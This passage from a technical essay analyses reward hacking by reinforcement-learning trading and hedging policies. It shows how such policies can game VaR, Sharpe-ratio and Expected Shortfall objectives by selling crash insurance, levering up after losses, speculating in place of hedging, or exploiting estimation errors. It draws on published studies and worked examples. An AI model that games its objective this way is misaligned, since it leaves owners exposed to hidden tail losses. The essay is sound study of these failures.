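The Commission found no evidence that managers had deliberately damaged the bank or knowingly taken incalculable risks just to earn a higher bonus. It concluded that the people who built the positions believed they were safe. UBS is therefore a poor example of a trader gaming a limit, but the incentive existed regardless, because each additional purchase earned income and added almost nothing to the measured risk. A policy rewarded for income minus a VaR penalty, and trained on the same five years of prices, would have had the same incentive.

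VaR's insensitivity to the size of tail losses was only part of the problem. The Commission found that the stress tests were too optimistic and that UBS had discarded harsher settings as unrealistic. An ES computed from the same calm history would very probably have missed the loss too, because that history contained no such loss. In its first-quarter report for 2008, quoted by Risk.net in *5,500 jobs to go at UBS as losses continue*, UBS said VaR was neither an adequate measure of the risks in such illiquid positions nor an appropriate tool for controlling them. It then removed its US mortgage exposures from the daily VaR calculation.

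## Raising the Sharpe ratio without better trading

Unlike VaR, the Sharpe ratio counts Seller's 12% loss in full, but a policy can still raise the ratio without trading better. Unusually large gains increase the standard deviation, which is the ratio's measure of risk, so giving up those gains can improve the score. A ratio calculated from past returns also leaves out losses that could have occurred but didn't.

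### A reward for each step

In the late 1990s, Moody and Saffell's *Reinforcement Learning for Trading* trained a policy on the *differential Sharpe ratio*, which measures how much the latest return changes a running estimate of the Sharpe ratio. This gave the policy a reward at every step.

The estimate uses a running average A of the returns and a running average B of the squared returns. After each return R, A moves by η(R − A) and B moves by η(R² − B), where η is a small number that sets how fast old returns fade. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Optimal Portfolio Allocation* (2026) sets η to about 1/252, a memory of roughly one trading year. The running Sharpe ratio is A/√(B − A²), and one step changes it by approximately ηD, where

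D = [B(R − A) − ½A(R² − B)] / (B − A²)^(3/2).

*Deep Reinforcement Learning in Factor Investment* (2025) derives this formula by keeping only the part of the change that is proportional to η. A and B are the values from before the step, and D is the policy's reward.

Suppose a policy's returns have so far looked like Holder's, so that A is 1 and B is 5, measured in per cent. Its next reward would be:

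| Next return | −2% | 0% | 3% | 5% | 10% | 12% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reward D | −1.81 | −0.31 | 1.00 | 1.25 | −0.31 | −1.81 |

The reward peaks at a return of B/A, which is 5% here, and falls for higher returns. A gain of 10% earns the same reward as no gain, and a gain of 12% earns the same as a loss of 2%. *Reinforcement Learning for Systematic FX Trading* (2021) points out this threshold and calls it counter-intuitive given how investors think about risk and reward.

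In the original experiment, Moody and Saffell's policy chose each month between the S&P 500 and Treasury bills, paying 0.5% per trade. From 1970 to 1994 it achieved a Sharpe ratio of 0.83, compared with 0.34 for simply holding the index, and accumulated more wealth. But the policy had little opportunity to manipulate the ratio, because it could only hold a long position, a short position of the same size, or neither, and its inputs were market and economic data and its own previous position. It could not sell options, vary its leverage or observe its own track record.

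### Giving up the best outcomes

In *Sharpening Sharpe Ratios*, Goetzmann, Ingersoll and colleagues (2002) imagine an analyst who always knows which shares will do best within an industry. The analyst buys the better half and bets against the rest. Among utilities, this strategy would have gained an average of 49% a year from 1981 to 1999, and never less than 33%. Its Sharpe ratio would have been only about 2.5, because the gains varied in size from year to year. Reducing every return to the lowest one would have made the ratio infinite.

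Real traders can't do that, but they can sell their best outcomes to somebody else. Goetzmann and colleagues worked out the ideal version. Since doubling a position doubles both its average return and its standard deviation, the size of the position doesn't affect the ratio, and they could fix the average gain at any value m. The problem is then to find the payoff with the smallest average square among those that cost nothing and gain m on average. If state i has probability pᵢ, and a payoff of 1 in that state costs qᵢ (with zero interest), the solution is

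xᵢ = m + (m/S²)(1 − qᵢ/pᵢ), with S² = Σ qᵢ²/pᵢ − 1,

where S is the highest Sharpe ratio available. The payoff falls in a straight line as the price-to-probability ratio rises. Crash states have the highest such ratios, so the largest losses go there.

The three-state market from the VaR-limit example above shows the effect. The table compares the payoff of the unrestricted investor, who maximises average log wealth, with the payoff that has the highest Sharpe ratio, scaled to the same average gain.

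| Gain or loss on 100 | Good (90%) | Slump (9%) | Crash (1%) | Average | Sharpe ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Log-wealth investor | 12.5 | −40.0 | −80.0 | 6.85 | 0.39 |
| Highest Sharpe ratio | 10.5 | −14.8 | −122.9 | 6.85 | 0.46 |

The second payoff gives up some of the gain in the good state and avoids most of the loss in the slump, but it loses more than the entire starting wealth in a crash.

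With a realistic index, the improvement in the true ratio is modest. Goetzmann and colleagues assume an expected return ten percentage points above the interest rate and a volatility of 15%. Over one year, the index has a Sharpe ratio of 0.631, and no payoff based on it can exceed 0.748. Someone comparing funds by their ratios would mistake that difference for nearly two percentage points of extra return a year. Simply selling 0.84 call options per unit of the index, at a strike about 1% above the starting price, achieves most of the improvement, raising the ratio to 0.731. Call options pay their buyers when the index rises above the strike, so this amounts to selling the large gains.

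Adding put options, which pay their holder when the index falls, brings the ratio to 0.743. This portfolio sells 2.58 puts per unit of the index at a strike 12% below the starting price, so a fall of about 37% would wipe it out. Measuring returns monthly instead of yearly shrinks the largest possible improvement in the ratio from 18.6% to 1.4%.

### Records without a crash

Much larger increases are possible when the ratio is estimated from a short record. A strategy that gains 1% a month with probability 79/80 and otherwise loses everything has an average monthly return of 79/80 × 1% − 1/80 × 100%, or about −0.26%, so its true Sharpe ratio is negative. But the chance of sixty months without a loss is (79/80)⁶⁰, or 47%. In such a record the standard deviation is zero and the measured ratio is infinite. Even if the monthly gains varied with a standard deviation of 0.5%, the annualised ratio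 would be about 7.

Training makes this worse because an optimiser can choose among strategies by their records. With ten independent strategies of this kind, the chance that at least one has a spotless five-year backtest is over 99%. The Sharpe ratio then doesn't penalise a large position, since it is the same at any size.

In an earlier example, *Risk Management for Hedge Funds* (Lo, 2001) used real prices to calculate what an invented fund, Capital Decimation Partners, would have earned from January 1992 to December 1999 by selling S&P 500 puts with strikes about 7% below the index.

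| 1992–1999 | Lo's fund | S&P 500 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average monthly return | 3.7% | 1.4% |
| Annual Sharpe ratio | 1.94 | 0.98 |
| Losing months out of 96 | 6 | 36 |
| Worst month | −18.3% | −8.9% |
| Total return | 2,721% | 367% |

The fund lost 18.3% in August 1998 and 16.2% in September, but gained 27% in October and finished the year up 87%. Its record looks excellent despite these losses, partly because the index never fell by more than 8.9% in a month. Lo's calculation involves no learned policy, but training one to maximise the Sharpe ratio over those eight years would have strongly favoured the same trade.

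Forbidding options would not prevent this. Lo's second imaginary fund only trades shares and borrows money, but it imitates the sale of a put by buying more of a share as its price falls and selling as it recovers. When the share in his example fell from $40.25 to $36.50 in a week, the fund's holding rose from 5,850 shares to 33,013. An investor who saw every trade might mistake the trades for an ordinary strategy of buying on dips.

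A real fund seems to have done something similar. Goetzmann and colleagues cite a *Wall Street Journal* report on Integral Investment Management, a Dallas hedge fund that boasted of the highest Sharpe ratio in the industry in 1998. Part of its strategy appears to have been selling puts on American share indices, and the Art Institute of Chicago lost nearly $43 million in the fund. The case is evidence about the loophole and about people who used it to sell a fund on its ratio.

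### Changing size after good or bad luck

A trader can also raise the ratio by changing leverage partway through the measurement period. Suppose the owner will judge a policy on its Sharpe ratio over two years. The first year is over, and the policy can run Holder at any size in the second. Goetzmann and colleagues show that the average monthly return to aim for is

(B/A) / (1 + 1/S²),

where A and B are the average return and average squared return so far, and S is the Sharpe ratio of the strategy available from now on. For Holder, S is 0.5 and the divisor is 5. The table assumes a standard deviation of 2% in the first year, and that the second year turns out exactly as expected.

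| First-year monthly average | Best size of Holder in year two | Two-year ratio at normal size | Two-year ratio at best size |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2% | 0.8 | 0.728 | 0.734 |
| 0.5% | 1.7 | 0.372 | 0.386 |
| −0.5% | As large as possible | 0.117 | Up to 0.333 |

The policy should trade slightly less after a lucky year, to protect its record, and take as much risk as it can after a losing year. Running Holder at five times its normal size already raises the expected Sharpe ratio from 0.117 to 0.29, and its worst month then loses 10% instead of 2%. Holder's prospects are the same in all three rows, so the owner has no reason to want these changes.

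The differential Sharpe ratio creates the same incentive. Its reward peaks at a return of B/A, and the rule above gives exactly the size of Holder that maximises the expected next reward. If A is negative, the expected reward keeps rising with size. A policy can learn this only if its state contains information about A and B, for instance through its past returns or current wealth.

The measurement period can also conflict with the owner's interests. *Implications of Sharpe Ratio as a Performance Measure in Multi-Period Settings* (Cvitanić, Lazrak and Wang, 2007) found that a manager who maximises a short-horizon Sharpe ratio harms an investor with a longer horizon. The loss was significant even when the investor's horizon was only a little longer, and it grew when high returns tended to follow low ones. The short memory in a differential Sharpe reward could cause a similar conflict.

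*Tackling Decision Processes with Non-Cumulative Objectives using Reinforcement Learning* (Nägele, Olle and colleagues, 2024) adds the mean return so far, the mean squared return and the number of steps to a policy's state, which gives the policy all the information it needs for the leverage rule. Each reward is the change in the exact Sharpe ratio, so the rewards add up to the final ratio. The paper also explains why the state must include information about past rewards, using a two-step problem where the score is the smaller of two rewards. The best second action depends on the first reward, and the paper's method learned to choose accordingly.

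They then trained policies to allocate money among 11 S&P 500 sector indices. The average Sharpe ratio in the training years was 13.33, compared with 10.51 for policies trained on the differential version. In the test years, the averages were 0.51 and 0.53. The policies had largely memorised the training period. One cannot tell from these averages whether the policies also took more risk after losses. Testing this would require giving the same policy the same market with different past records and comparing its positions.

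*Recursive Reward Aggregation* (2025) also trains on the exact Sharpe ratio, on the grounds that the differential version is inconsistent with it. This makes the reward match the Sharpe ratio more closely, but it doesn't make the Sharpe ratio a better measure of what the owner wants.

### What trained policies have done

The option-selling payoff and the leverage rule are derived mathematically. Evidence from trained policies is less direct and mostly concerns milder faults.

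*Risk-averse policies for natural gas futures trading using distributional reinforcement learning* (2025) found that a reward based on the Sharpe ratio made the learned policies perform better but not more cautiously. The paper suggests that dividing by the standard deviation mainly put the rewards on a convenient scale for learning. The reward would have failed an owner who chose it to restrain risk, but that alone doesn't show that the policies exploited it.

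In *Realistic Market Impact Modeling for Reinforcement Learning Trading Environments*, Abbade and Costa (2026) come closer to showing a trade-off. They trained stock-trading policies on a differential Sharpe reward minus a penalty for drawdown, the fall in a portfolio's value from its previous peak. They then searched for the training settings that gave the highest Sharpe ratio on later data. They report that the chosen settings can increase drawdowns while improving the ratio. Whether that made the owner worse off depends on how they weigh larger drawdowns against the extra return.

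A policy can also reduce its measured risk by not trading. *Agentic AI in Automated Markets* (2026) describes a learned policy that stopped holding any position in the cryptocurrencies AAVE and SUI under a strong penalty for volatility. The paper calls this a degenerate solution. Each configuration had only one training run, so the result may have been an accident of training.

The option-selling payoff is most likely to emerge where a policy can trade options. *Deep Learning for Options Trading* (2024) trains neural networks directly on the Sharpe ratio to trade straddles, which combine a call and a put on the same share. Selling straddles brings in a premium but loses heavily if the price moves sharply in either direction, much like Seller's business. To tell whether a network had learned to do this, one would need to know how often it sells straddles and how much it would lose in a crash,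 since a high Sharpe ratio would not show it.

### A manipulation-proof measure

Goetzmann, Ingersoll, Spiegel and Welch proposed a replacement in *Portfolio Performance Manipulation and Manipulation-proof Performance Measures* (2007), after finding that gaming can substantially distort popular measures even when trading costs are high. Their measure is

Θ = 1/((1 − c)Δt) × ln[(1/T) Σ ((1 + rₜ)/(1 + fₜ))^(1−c)],

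where T is the number of returns, Δt is the length of each period in years, rₜ is the policy's return and fₜ the risk-free rate. The number c sets how strongly the measure penalises risk. Θ is an annual rate: a riskless asset that beat the risk-free rate by Θ would get the same score.

*Comparison of Manipulation-proof Measures on Hungarian Data* (Rácz, 2019) sets out the four conditions behind the formula. First, the measure must give a single score. Second, the score must depend on percentage returns, not on the amount of money managed. Third, an investor with no special information must not be able to raise the expected score by departing from the benchmark, while an informed investor must be able to. Fourth, the measure must be consistent with the standard theory of market equilibrium.

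The score meets these conditions by rising with higher returns but falling more for a loss than it rises for an equal gain. As a result, extra leverage stops helping at some point. The score also adds each period separately, so the best position this month does not depend on last month's return. This removes the incentive to increase risk after a loss.

With c = 3 and a risk-free rate of zero, Holder scores 11.2% a year and Seller 3.5%. If Seller trades at five times the size, its Sharpe ratio stays at 0.14 but its score drops to −188%.

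The protection depends on the value of c. According to Rácz, the benchmark is the best choice for an uninformed investor when c equals the log of the benchmark's expected return minus the log of the risk-free return, all divided by the variance of the benchmark's log return. For the index in the 2002 calculations, that value is about 4.4. If the designer set c to 2 instead, a policy with no skill could raise its expected score by holding the index at about 2.2 times leverage. Rácz reports that the 2007 paper used values between 2 and 4.

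Like an expected-utility limit, the measure cannot account for a loss that is missing from the data. The strategy with a 79/80 chance of gaining 1% scores minus infinity in any record that includes its total loss. In the 47% of five-year records without that loss, it scores 11.9%, slightly above Holder's true score. "Manipulation-proof" describes the expected score over all possible outcomes, and a short backtest doesn't include all of them.

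A sound performance measure does not guarantee a sound payment scheme. *Gaming Performance Fees by Portfolio Managers* proves that managers without skill can game any pay scheme meant to reward superior performance, even one that postpones bonuses or penalises losses. This matters to a firm that pays an outside developer according to a trading policy's results.

### Adding several ratios together

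Another idea is to combine measures, so that a policy cannot do well by exploiting just one. Srivastava, Aryan and Singh (2025), in *Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning Reward for Financial Trading*, argue that rewards based on a single measure can encourage reward hacking. They propose

reward = w₁ × annual return − w₂ × downside risk + w₃ × differential return + w₄ × Treynor ratio.

Downside risk is the square root of the average squared loss, with gains counted as zero. The differential return and the Treynor ratio both divide a return by beta, which measures how strongly a portfolio moves with the market. The differential return uses the average return above a benchmark, and the Treynor ratio uses the annual return above the risk-free rate.

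Unlike the Sharpe ratio, the combination does not penalise large gains. But all four of its terms are calculated from the same returns. If those returns include no crash, the strategy that gains 1% a month has an annual return of 12.7% and no measured downside risk, so combining the measures does not reveal the risk of a crash.

Goetzmann and colleagues had noted that a trader can make the Treynor ratio, which divides excess return by beta, as large as desired by reducing beta. A policy that earns 2% a year above the risk-free rate with a beta of 0.01 has a ratio of 2, while a market portfolio that earns 8% above it with a beta of 1 has a ratio of 0.08. If beta is negative, a negative excess return gives a positive ratio. A policy that trails the risk-free rate by 5% with a beta of −0.5 has a ratio of +0.1, the same as one that beats it by 10% with a beta of 1. Srivastava and colleagues argue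 that their reward is bounded because beta typically lies between 0.3 and 3. That may hold for ordinary shares, but their policy can take long, short or neutral positions, so it can move its own beta outside that range.

The experiments by Srivastava and colleagues don't test the claim about reward hacking. On Nvidia shares, their policy reached a peak profit of 42% with a maximum drawdown of 8%, while competing strategies on a commercial platform reached 38% with drawdowns of up to 15%. On Costco shares, peak profits were 22% for the policy and 20% for the competitors. Those competitors differ from the policy in much more than their reward. Srivastava and colleagues did not train the same policy on the Sharpe ratio or on return alone, and they did not remove the reward's terms one at a time. A proper test would train otherwise identical policies on the single and combined rewards, allow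 both to sell crash insurance and vary their beta, and then compare their losses in crashes that were not in the training data.

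## Hedging policies that turn to speculation

A bank that sells an option usually trades the underlying share to offset what it will owe the option's buyer, not to bet on the share's price. A policy trained to hedge in this way can also improve its score by betting on the share, because the usual objective measures only the final result. Money made by betting counts as much as money saved by hedging.

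### From delta hedging to deep hedging

The standard method is delta hedging. An option's delta is the change in its price when the share price rises by 1. A bank that has sold a call with a delta of 0.5 holds half a share, and adjusts the holding as the delta changes. In the Black–Scholes model, where trading is continuous and free, this strategy reproduces the option's payoff exactly. In practice banks trade at intervals and pay trading costs, so some error remains.

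Buehler, Gonon and colleagues (2018), in *Deep Hedging*, replaced the formula with a neural network. A simulator generates many possible price paths. At each step of a path, the network receives market information, such as the price and its volatility, together with its previous holding, and outputs the number of shares to hold next. At the end of the path, the program calculates the hedging error

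ξ = Z − V,

where Z is what the bank owes the buyer and V is the value of the hedging portfolio, including the premium and after trading costs. A positive error is a shortfall. From a batch of N errors, the program estimates ES at level a as

ES = v + [1/((1 − a)N)] × Σ max(ξᵢ − v, 0),

where v is the VaR of the batch at the same level. It then works out how a small change in each of the network's adjustable numbers would affect the ES, shifts them all slightly in the direction that lowers it, and repeats the process with a new batch. Nothing in this procedure mentions delta or requires the policy to offset the option.

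The 2018 experiments gave the policies little reason to speculate, because the simulated prices had no drift, meaning they did not rise or fall on average. Buehler and colleagues prove that, without drift, a policy with nothing to hedge can't lower its ES by trading. They also note that in other markets, if a policy can put unlimited money into a statistical arbitrage (the ρ-arbitrage of the section on rare losses), the lowest achievable risk is minus infinity. Their example is selling options.

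### A hedge plus a bet

Suppose a share costs 100 and will either rise to 110, with probability 0.6, or fall to 90. Interest is zero. A bank sells a call for 5 that pays the buyer 10 if the share rises. Holding half a share hedges the call perfectly. If the share rises, the bank collects 5 for the option, gains 5 on the share and owes 10. If it falls, the bank collects 5, loses 5 and owes nothing.

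Now let the policy hold x extra shares. Its final result is a gain of 10x or a loss of 10x. ES at the 90% level covers the worst 10% of outcomes, all of which are losses, so it equals 10x and the best choice is x = 0. ES at the 10% level covers the worst 90% of outcomes, which include all of the falls and most of the rises. It equals

(0.4 × 10x − 0.5 × 10x) / 0.9 = −1.11x.

Each extra share therefore lowers the ES by 1.11, so no holding is optimal. With 100 extra shares, the bank loses 1,000 if the share falls, on an option it sold for 5. Hedging turns into betting at a level of 20%, or at 2p − 1 for a share that rises with probability p, where p is above one half.

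Horikawa and Nakagawa (2025), in *ディープヘッジとデルタヘッジの関連性と統計的裁定戦略の活用*, present a general version of this result, which they first published in 2024. They prove that the learned hedge equals the delta hedge plus a statistical arbitrage. Write G(δ) for the trading gains of a strategy δ, and Δ for the delta hedge. If the delta hedge reproduces the payoff, then Z = p₀ + G(Δ), where p₀ is the option's price. A bank that charges p₀ and follows δ ends with

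p₀ − Z + G(δ) = G(δ) − G(Δ) = G(δ − Δ).

The option no longer appears in the problem, so minimising the risk of the final result is the same as finding the pure bet, δ − Δ, with the lowest measured risk and adding it to the delta hedge. If no bet has a lower measured risk than holding nothing, the policy learns the delta hedge.

The theorem assumes zero interest, no trading costs, an option that trading can reproduce, and a single best bet. When ES meets the last condition, the best bet is usually no bet. Doubling a bet doubles its ES, so a trader with no limit on bet size either has no bet worth adding or has one with no best size.

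Horikawa and Nakagawa's main experiment therefore used the entropic risk measure, log E[exp(−θX)]/θ, where X is the final result and θ sets the aversion to risk. Its penalty grows faster than the bet as bets get larger. They trained a policy to hedge a call on a share priced at 1, with a drift of 5% a year, a volatility of 20%, θ = 1 and 20 trades. On 10,000 simulated paths, the policy beat delta hedging on average but had large tail losses. They conclude that it prioritised profit over hedging.

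In the Black–Scholes model with zero interest, the standard formula for the value of the best speculative holding under this measure is μ/(θσ²), where μ is the drift and σ the volatility. At a drift of 5%, that gives 0.05/0.04 = 1.25 shares, while the hedge for a call struck at the current price needs only a little over half a share. At a drift of 20%, the speculative holding grows to 5 shares. When Horikawa and Nakagawa raised the drift from zero to 20%, the gap between the learned hedge and the delta hedge widened, but it stayed near zero after they subtracted the speculative holding calculated from the formula.

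When they repeated the test with ES at the 50% level, the gap instead stayed near zero at every drift. They suggest that ES might justify ignoring the drift, but a later experiment puts this in doubt.

### Training on prices without drift

Three years before that theorem, Buehler, Murray and colleagues (2021) split the learned policy similarly in a second paper with the main title *Deep Hedging*. With exponential utility, which leads to the entropic measure, and no trading costs, the best policy is the sum of a true hedge and a profit-seeking strategy unrelated to the option. This result holds even when trading can't reproduce the option.

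They object to the profit-seeking part mainly because it depends on an unreliable estimate. The S&P 500 had risen over the preceding ten years, so a machine trained on that record would learn to profit by owning shares and selling puts. In the example with 1.25 extra shares, if the true drift were zero, the bank would hold a large position that earns nothing on average.

Their remedy changes the probabilities of the simulated paths. They first train a policy with nothing to hedge, so it can learn only the bet. They then weight each path in proportion to exp(−θG), where G is the bet's gain on that path. This gives less weight to paths on which the bet did well and brings the average gain from any trade to zero. Finally, they train the hedging policy on the reweighted paths.

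In the two-outcome market above, the weights are 0.83 for the rise and 1.25 for the fall, which makes the two equally likely. Each extra share then raises the ES at the 10% level by 1.11 instead of lowering it, so the policy no longer benefits from buying them. When trading is costly, the method only has to make the average gain on each instrument smaller than the cost of trading it, so some drift can remain.

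Buehler and colleagues tested the method on 100,000 simulated 30-day paths of the EURO STOXX 50 index and its options. After reweighting the paths, they trained a new policy to look for profitable bets, and its gains clustered tightly around zero. They also hedged a digital call, which pays a fixed amount if the index ends above a set level, in a market simulated by a neural network. The results of the policy trained on reweighted paths had thinner tails than those of the ordinary policy. Subtracting the pure bet from the ordinary policy made the two distributions match, as expected from the split.

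They then shifted the probabilities of the test paths. A fairly small shift made the ordinary policy's results much worse but hardly changed those of the policy trained without drift. Because they chose shifts that would hurt the ordinary policy, the test shows how fragile that policy can be, not how it would perform in a typical market.

Reweighting has a drawback for some owners. Options tend to be expensive relative to what they pay on average, so a good hedger might reasonably buy fewer of them. Reweighting removes this information along with the incentive to speculate.

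### Policies trained at eight ES levels

The theorem of Horikawa and Nakagawa covers options that trading can reproduce exactly. In *Is the Difference between Deep Hedging and Delta Hedging a Statistical Arbitrage?*, François, Gauthier and colleagues (2024) tested whether speculation also appears with options that trading can't reproduce exactly. They simulated share prices with a GJR-GARCH model, in which a price fall raises volatility more than an equal rise does. They fitted the model to daily S&P 500 returns from January 2016 to December 2020.

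The average log return in the fitted model is 0.06% a day, or about 15% a year, while borrowing costs 2.66% a year, so buying shares on credit is very profitable in the simulator. The bet is also uncertain, because at a volatility of around 15% a year, roughly what the option's price implies, five years of data leave a standard error of nearly 7 percentage points on the average annual return.

François and colleagues trained a separate policy at each of eight ES levels on 400,000 paths and tested it on another 100,000. Each policy had sold one 63-day call, priced at 3.16, with a strike equal to the initial share price of 100. The policy could trade only the share and cash, once a day, without trading costs. Its inputs were the share price, the volatility, the time left and the value of its own portfolio.

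To look for speculation, they subtracted the delta hedge from the learned hedge and treated the difference, the overlay, as a trading strategy that starts with no money. The overlay is a statistical arbitrage if its ES is negative at the level used in training. They also regressed the learned positions on the delta-hedging positions. The R² in the table is the share of the variation in the learned positions that the delta hedge explains.

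| ES level | ES of learned hedge minus ES of delta hedge | ES of overlay | Average profit of overlay | R² |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | −1.368 | −1.306 | 1.372 | 0.003 |
| 5% | −1.351 | −1.167 | 1.372 | 0.003 |
| 10% | −1.325 | −1.038 | 1.371 | 0.003 |
| 20% | −1.256 | −0.807 | 1.371 | 0.003 |
| 50% | −0.791 | 0.071 | 1.370 | 0.003 |
| 85% | −0.129 | 1.208 | −0.039 | 0.773 |
| 90% | −0.128 | 1.599 | −0.225 | 0.816 |
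| 95% | −0.121 | 2.121 | −0.369 | 0.808 |

At levels from 1% to 20%, the overlay is a statistical arbitrage, and the learned positions are almost unrelated to the delta hedge. François and colleagues conclude that the policy has mostly stopped hedging. The overlay earns a high average profit but has a very fat left tail, so its losses can be extreme.

At the 50% level, the overlay narrowly fails the formal test, with an ES of 0.071. But it earns the same average profit as at the lower levels, and its positions are just as unrelated to the delta hedge. François and colleagues still consider it similar to a statistical arbitrage. At levels of 85% and above, the speculation disappears. The overlay loses money on average, and the learned hedge becomes an adjusted version of the delta hedge.

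The 50% row also shows a weakness in the test. When the delta hedge is perfect, the learned policy has the same risk as the overlay alone. When the delta hedge leaves errors, the overlay can look slightly risky alone but still lower the total ES, as it does here by 0.791. At 95%, the overlay would be dangerous without the option but reduces risk in combination with it. A positive ES for the overlay is therefore weak evidence against speculation.

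Comparing the improvement in ES with the change in average profit is more informative. At the 1% level, the learned policy lowers ES by 1.368 and earns 1.372 more than the delta hedge, so extra profit accounts for practically all of the improvement. At the 95% level, the learned policy lowers ES by 0.121 and earns 0.369 less, so it trades profit for lower risk, as a hedge should.

François and colleagues suggest that the 50% result might also show that drift removal misses some speculation, since a policy can speculate without a formal statistical arbitrage. This worry seems to come from using "statistical arbitrage" in two ways. François and colleagues apply the term to a trade with negative ES, whereas the 2021 method removes every trade with a positive average gain. The overlay at 50% earns 1.370 on average, so reweighting should eliminate its profit too. A low ES level would still be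 a poor choice on driftless paths, because training would only weakly favor hedging.

### Signs of a policy at its borrowing cap

The average profit in the first five rows hardly changes, although the objective changes a great deal. The likely explanation is a limit on borrowing. François and colleagues did not allow the policy to borrow more than B = 100, so its holding was

min(network's output, (V + B)/S),

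where V is the current value of the portfolio and S is the share price. At the start, this allows (3.16 + 100)/100 = 1.03 shares. Since ES scales with the size of a bet, training should push the policy to the cap at any level where speculation pays.

François and colleagues don't report how often the policies reached the cap, but their figures can be used to check the payoff. A policy that has sold one call and buys 1.03 shares at the start makes a profit of about 3.1 if the share ends at 105 and 3.5 if it ends at 115, because the option cancels nearly all further gains on the shares above 100. The policy loses 7.4 if the share ends at 90 and 17.8 if it ends at 80. This is almost the payoff from selling a put, even though the policy can't trade options.

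The learned policies have the same profile. At the 10% level, the average profit over the worst 90% of outcomes is 1.767, and at the 20% level, the average over the worst 80% is 1.575. If the two policies are effectively the same, profits between the 80th and 90th percentiles must average (0.9 × 1.767 − 0.8 × 1.575)/0.1 = 3.30. The same calculation gives about 3.2 between the 50th and 80th percentiles, and 3.5 between the 95th and 99th. Profits are nearly flat across the better half of outcomes and match those the capped position would produce.

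So the five policies very probably all learned to borrow the maximum and buy shares. If so, the average profit of 1.37 reflects the cap more than it reflects ES. With B = 1,000, the policy could start with ten shares. The formula limits only purchases, so it would not restrain a policy that learned to bet on a falling price by selling borrowed shares.

The cap was added because policies without it tended to learn doubling strategies, as François, Gauthier and colleagues (2024) report in *Enhancing Deep Hedging of Options with Implied Volatility Surface Feedback Information*. After a loss, the policy raised its holding by several orders of magnitude, and kept doing so until it had recovered the money. The ES policies in that paper used levels of 95% and 99%, which suggests that a strict level is not enough to prevent this when borrowing is unlimited.

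A training sample can miss the danger of doubling. Someone who bets 1 on a fair coin and doubles the stake after each loss wins 1 unless the losses continue until the money or time runs out. Twenty losses in a row cost more than a million, but happen about once in a million attempts. With one attempt per path, there is a 68% chance that 400,000 training paths contain no such run. ES calculated on those paths would then be the same, at any level, as for a certain gain of 1.

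### A later study that found no overlay

In *Deep Hedging with Options Using the Implied Volatility Surface*, François, Gauthier and colleagues (2025) gave their policies more room to speculate by letting them trade an 84-day call option as well as the share. Each policy had sold a 63-day straddle. It received information about the implied volatility surface, which summarises the volatility that option prices imply for different strikes and maturities. The simulator was based on S&P 500 data from 1996 to 2020.

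François and colleagues compared the policies with delta-gamma hedging, which also offsets changes in the delta. At the 95% ES level, the overlay's ES was positive at every trading cost they tried, ranging from 1.58 to 1.78. Its profits were either symmetric around zero or tilted towards losses. They conclude that the policies did not speculate.

They report a similar result for the semi-mean squared error, which averages the squares of the shortfalls and counts gains as zero. But this measure can never be negative, so any overlay would have passed the test, however speculative it was. Only the ES figures are informative, and they have the weakness described above.

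They also measured the correlation between the policy's option holdings and the option's risk premium, which is the gap between its average discounted payoff and its price. The correlations were between −0.001 and −0.006. This is evidence that the policies were not timing their trades to collect the premium, but the test would not detect a policy that held a constant speculative position.

The hedging results are stronger evidence. Without trading costs, the learned policy reduced the 95% ES from 1.927 to 0.514, while its average profit rose only from 0.069 to 0.087, too little to explain the improvement. The earlier study with the borrowing cap had a similar result. On a 63-day call, François and colleagues reduced the 95% ES from 1.80 to 1.27 compared with delta hedging, and the average profit rose from 0.36 to 0.38.

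These findings do not contradict the results at low ES levels, because the 2025 study did not test any. The study also added a penalty against speculation to the training objective, proportional to how often a policy's shortfall at any time exceeded the initial value of its hedging portfolio. François and colleagues tried four penalty strengths and kept the one that made such shortfalls rarest, at below 0.025% of paths. Their finding of no overlay therefore applies only to a strict ES level combined with this penalty.

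### A badly chosen objective or a hacked one

A sceptic might say that the policies trained at low ES levels did what the designer asked. ES at the 1% level averages over 99% of outcomes, so minimising it is close to maximising average profit, and borrowing to buy shares in a rising market raises average profit. François and colleagues accept part of this argument. They write that a low level doesn't match the aim of limiting the variability of the hedging error, and that deep hedging works as intended when ES is set at a suitable level.

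But reward hacking often involves a badly chosen objective, and neither definition in the first section excludes cases where the designer made a mistake. If delta hedging is the base policy, higher profit goes with a smaller shortfall on its paths, so average profit is a reasonable proxy as long as everyone hedges. Optimising average profit leads to the capped position, which loses 7.4 when the share falls to 90, whereas the ES of the delta hedge at the 95% level is only 3.2. This is reward hacking if the owner wanted protection against large losses, because they would be worse off than with the base policy, but not if they wanted average profit and accepted the risk.

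The results from 1% to 20% are weak evidence about ordinary practice, because few people would hedge at those levels. The 50% result is harder to dismiss. Horikawa and Nakagawa saw no speculation at that level and suggested that designers might be able to ignore the drift. A designer who did so in the market of François and colleagues would have trained a policy that speculates. The two experiments differ in their volatility model, number of trades and limits on borrowing, so it isn't clear which difference explains the conflicting results.

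One alternative is an objective that gives no credit for gains, such as the semi-mean squared error. François and colleagues expect such an objective to reduce profits. In their study with the borrowing cap, the policy trained on the semi-mean squared error earned only slightly less on average than the one trained on ES at 95% (0.374 compared with 0.380).

An ES level that is safe in one market may also be unsafe in another. In the two-outcome example, betting lowers ES at levels below 20% when the share rises with probability 0.6, and at levels below 98% when that probability is 0.99. François and colleagues tested one option in one fitted market, and their policies switched from speculation to hedging between 50% and 85%. In a simulator with more attractive bets, the switch would occur at a higher level.

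## Profiting from errors in the data and the simulator

Position B, the crash insurance that passes an ES limit at any size, would pass even if the risk manager knew the exact probability of a crash. Better data would not fix this, because the fault is in the design of the measure. A well-designed measure can also fail, because its estimate comes from a limited record of prices or from a simulator built on one. Errors in the estimate will make some positions look safer than they are, and an optimiser will tend to find them.

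Herdegen and Khan (2020), in *Mean-ρ portfolio selection and ρ-arbitrage for coherent risk measures*, study risk measures that scale with position size, as VaR and ES do. They prove that no such measure can rule out ρ-arbitrage unless it is as conservative as the worst-case measure, which counts only the largest possible loss. But a risk manager who avoids this design fault by switching to the worst-case measure has to estimate the largest possible loss, usually from the largest loss on record, and an optimiser can easily exploit that estimate.

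### Picking the asset that looks safest

Suppose five assets each have a true ES of 10 per unit, and a risk model estimates these from a short record as 7, 9, 10, 11 and 13. The estimates are correct on average. A policy that may hold only one asset, with an ES limit of 10, can take its largest position in the asset estimated at 7. Since ES scales with position size, it can hold 10/7, or about 1.43, units. The measured ES is then 10, but the true ES is 14.3.

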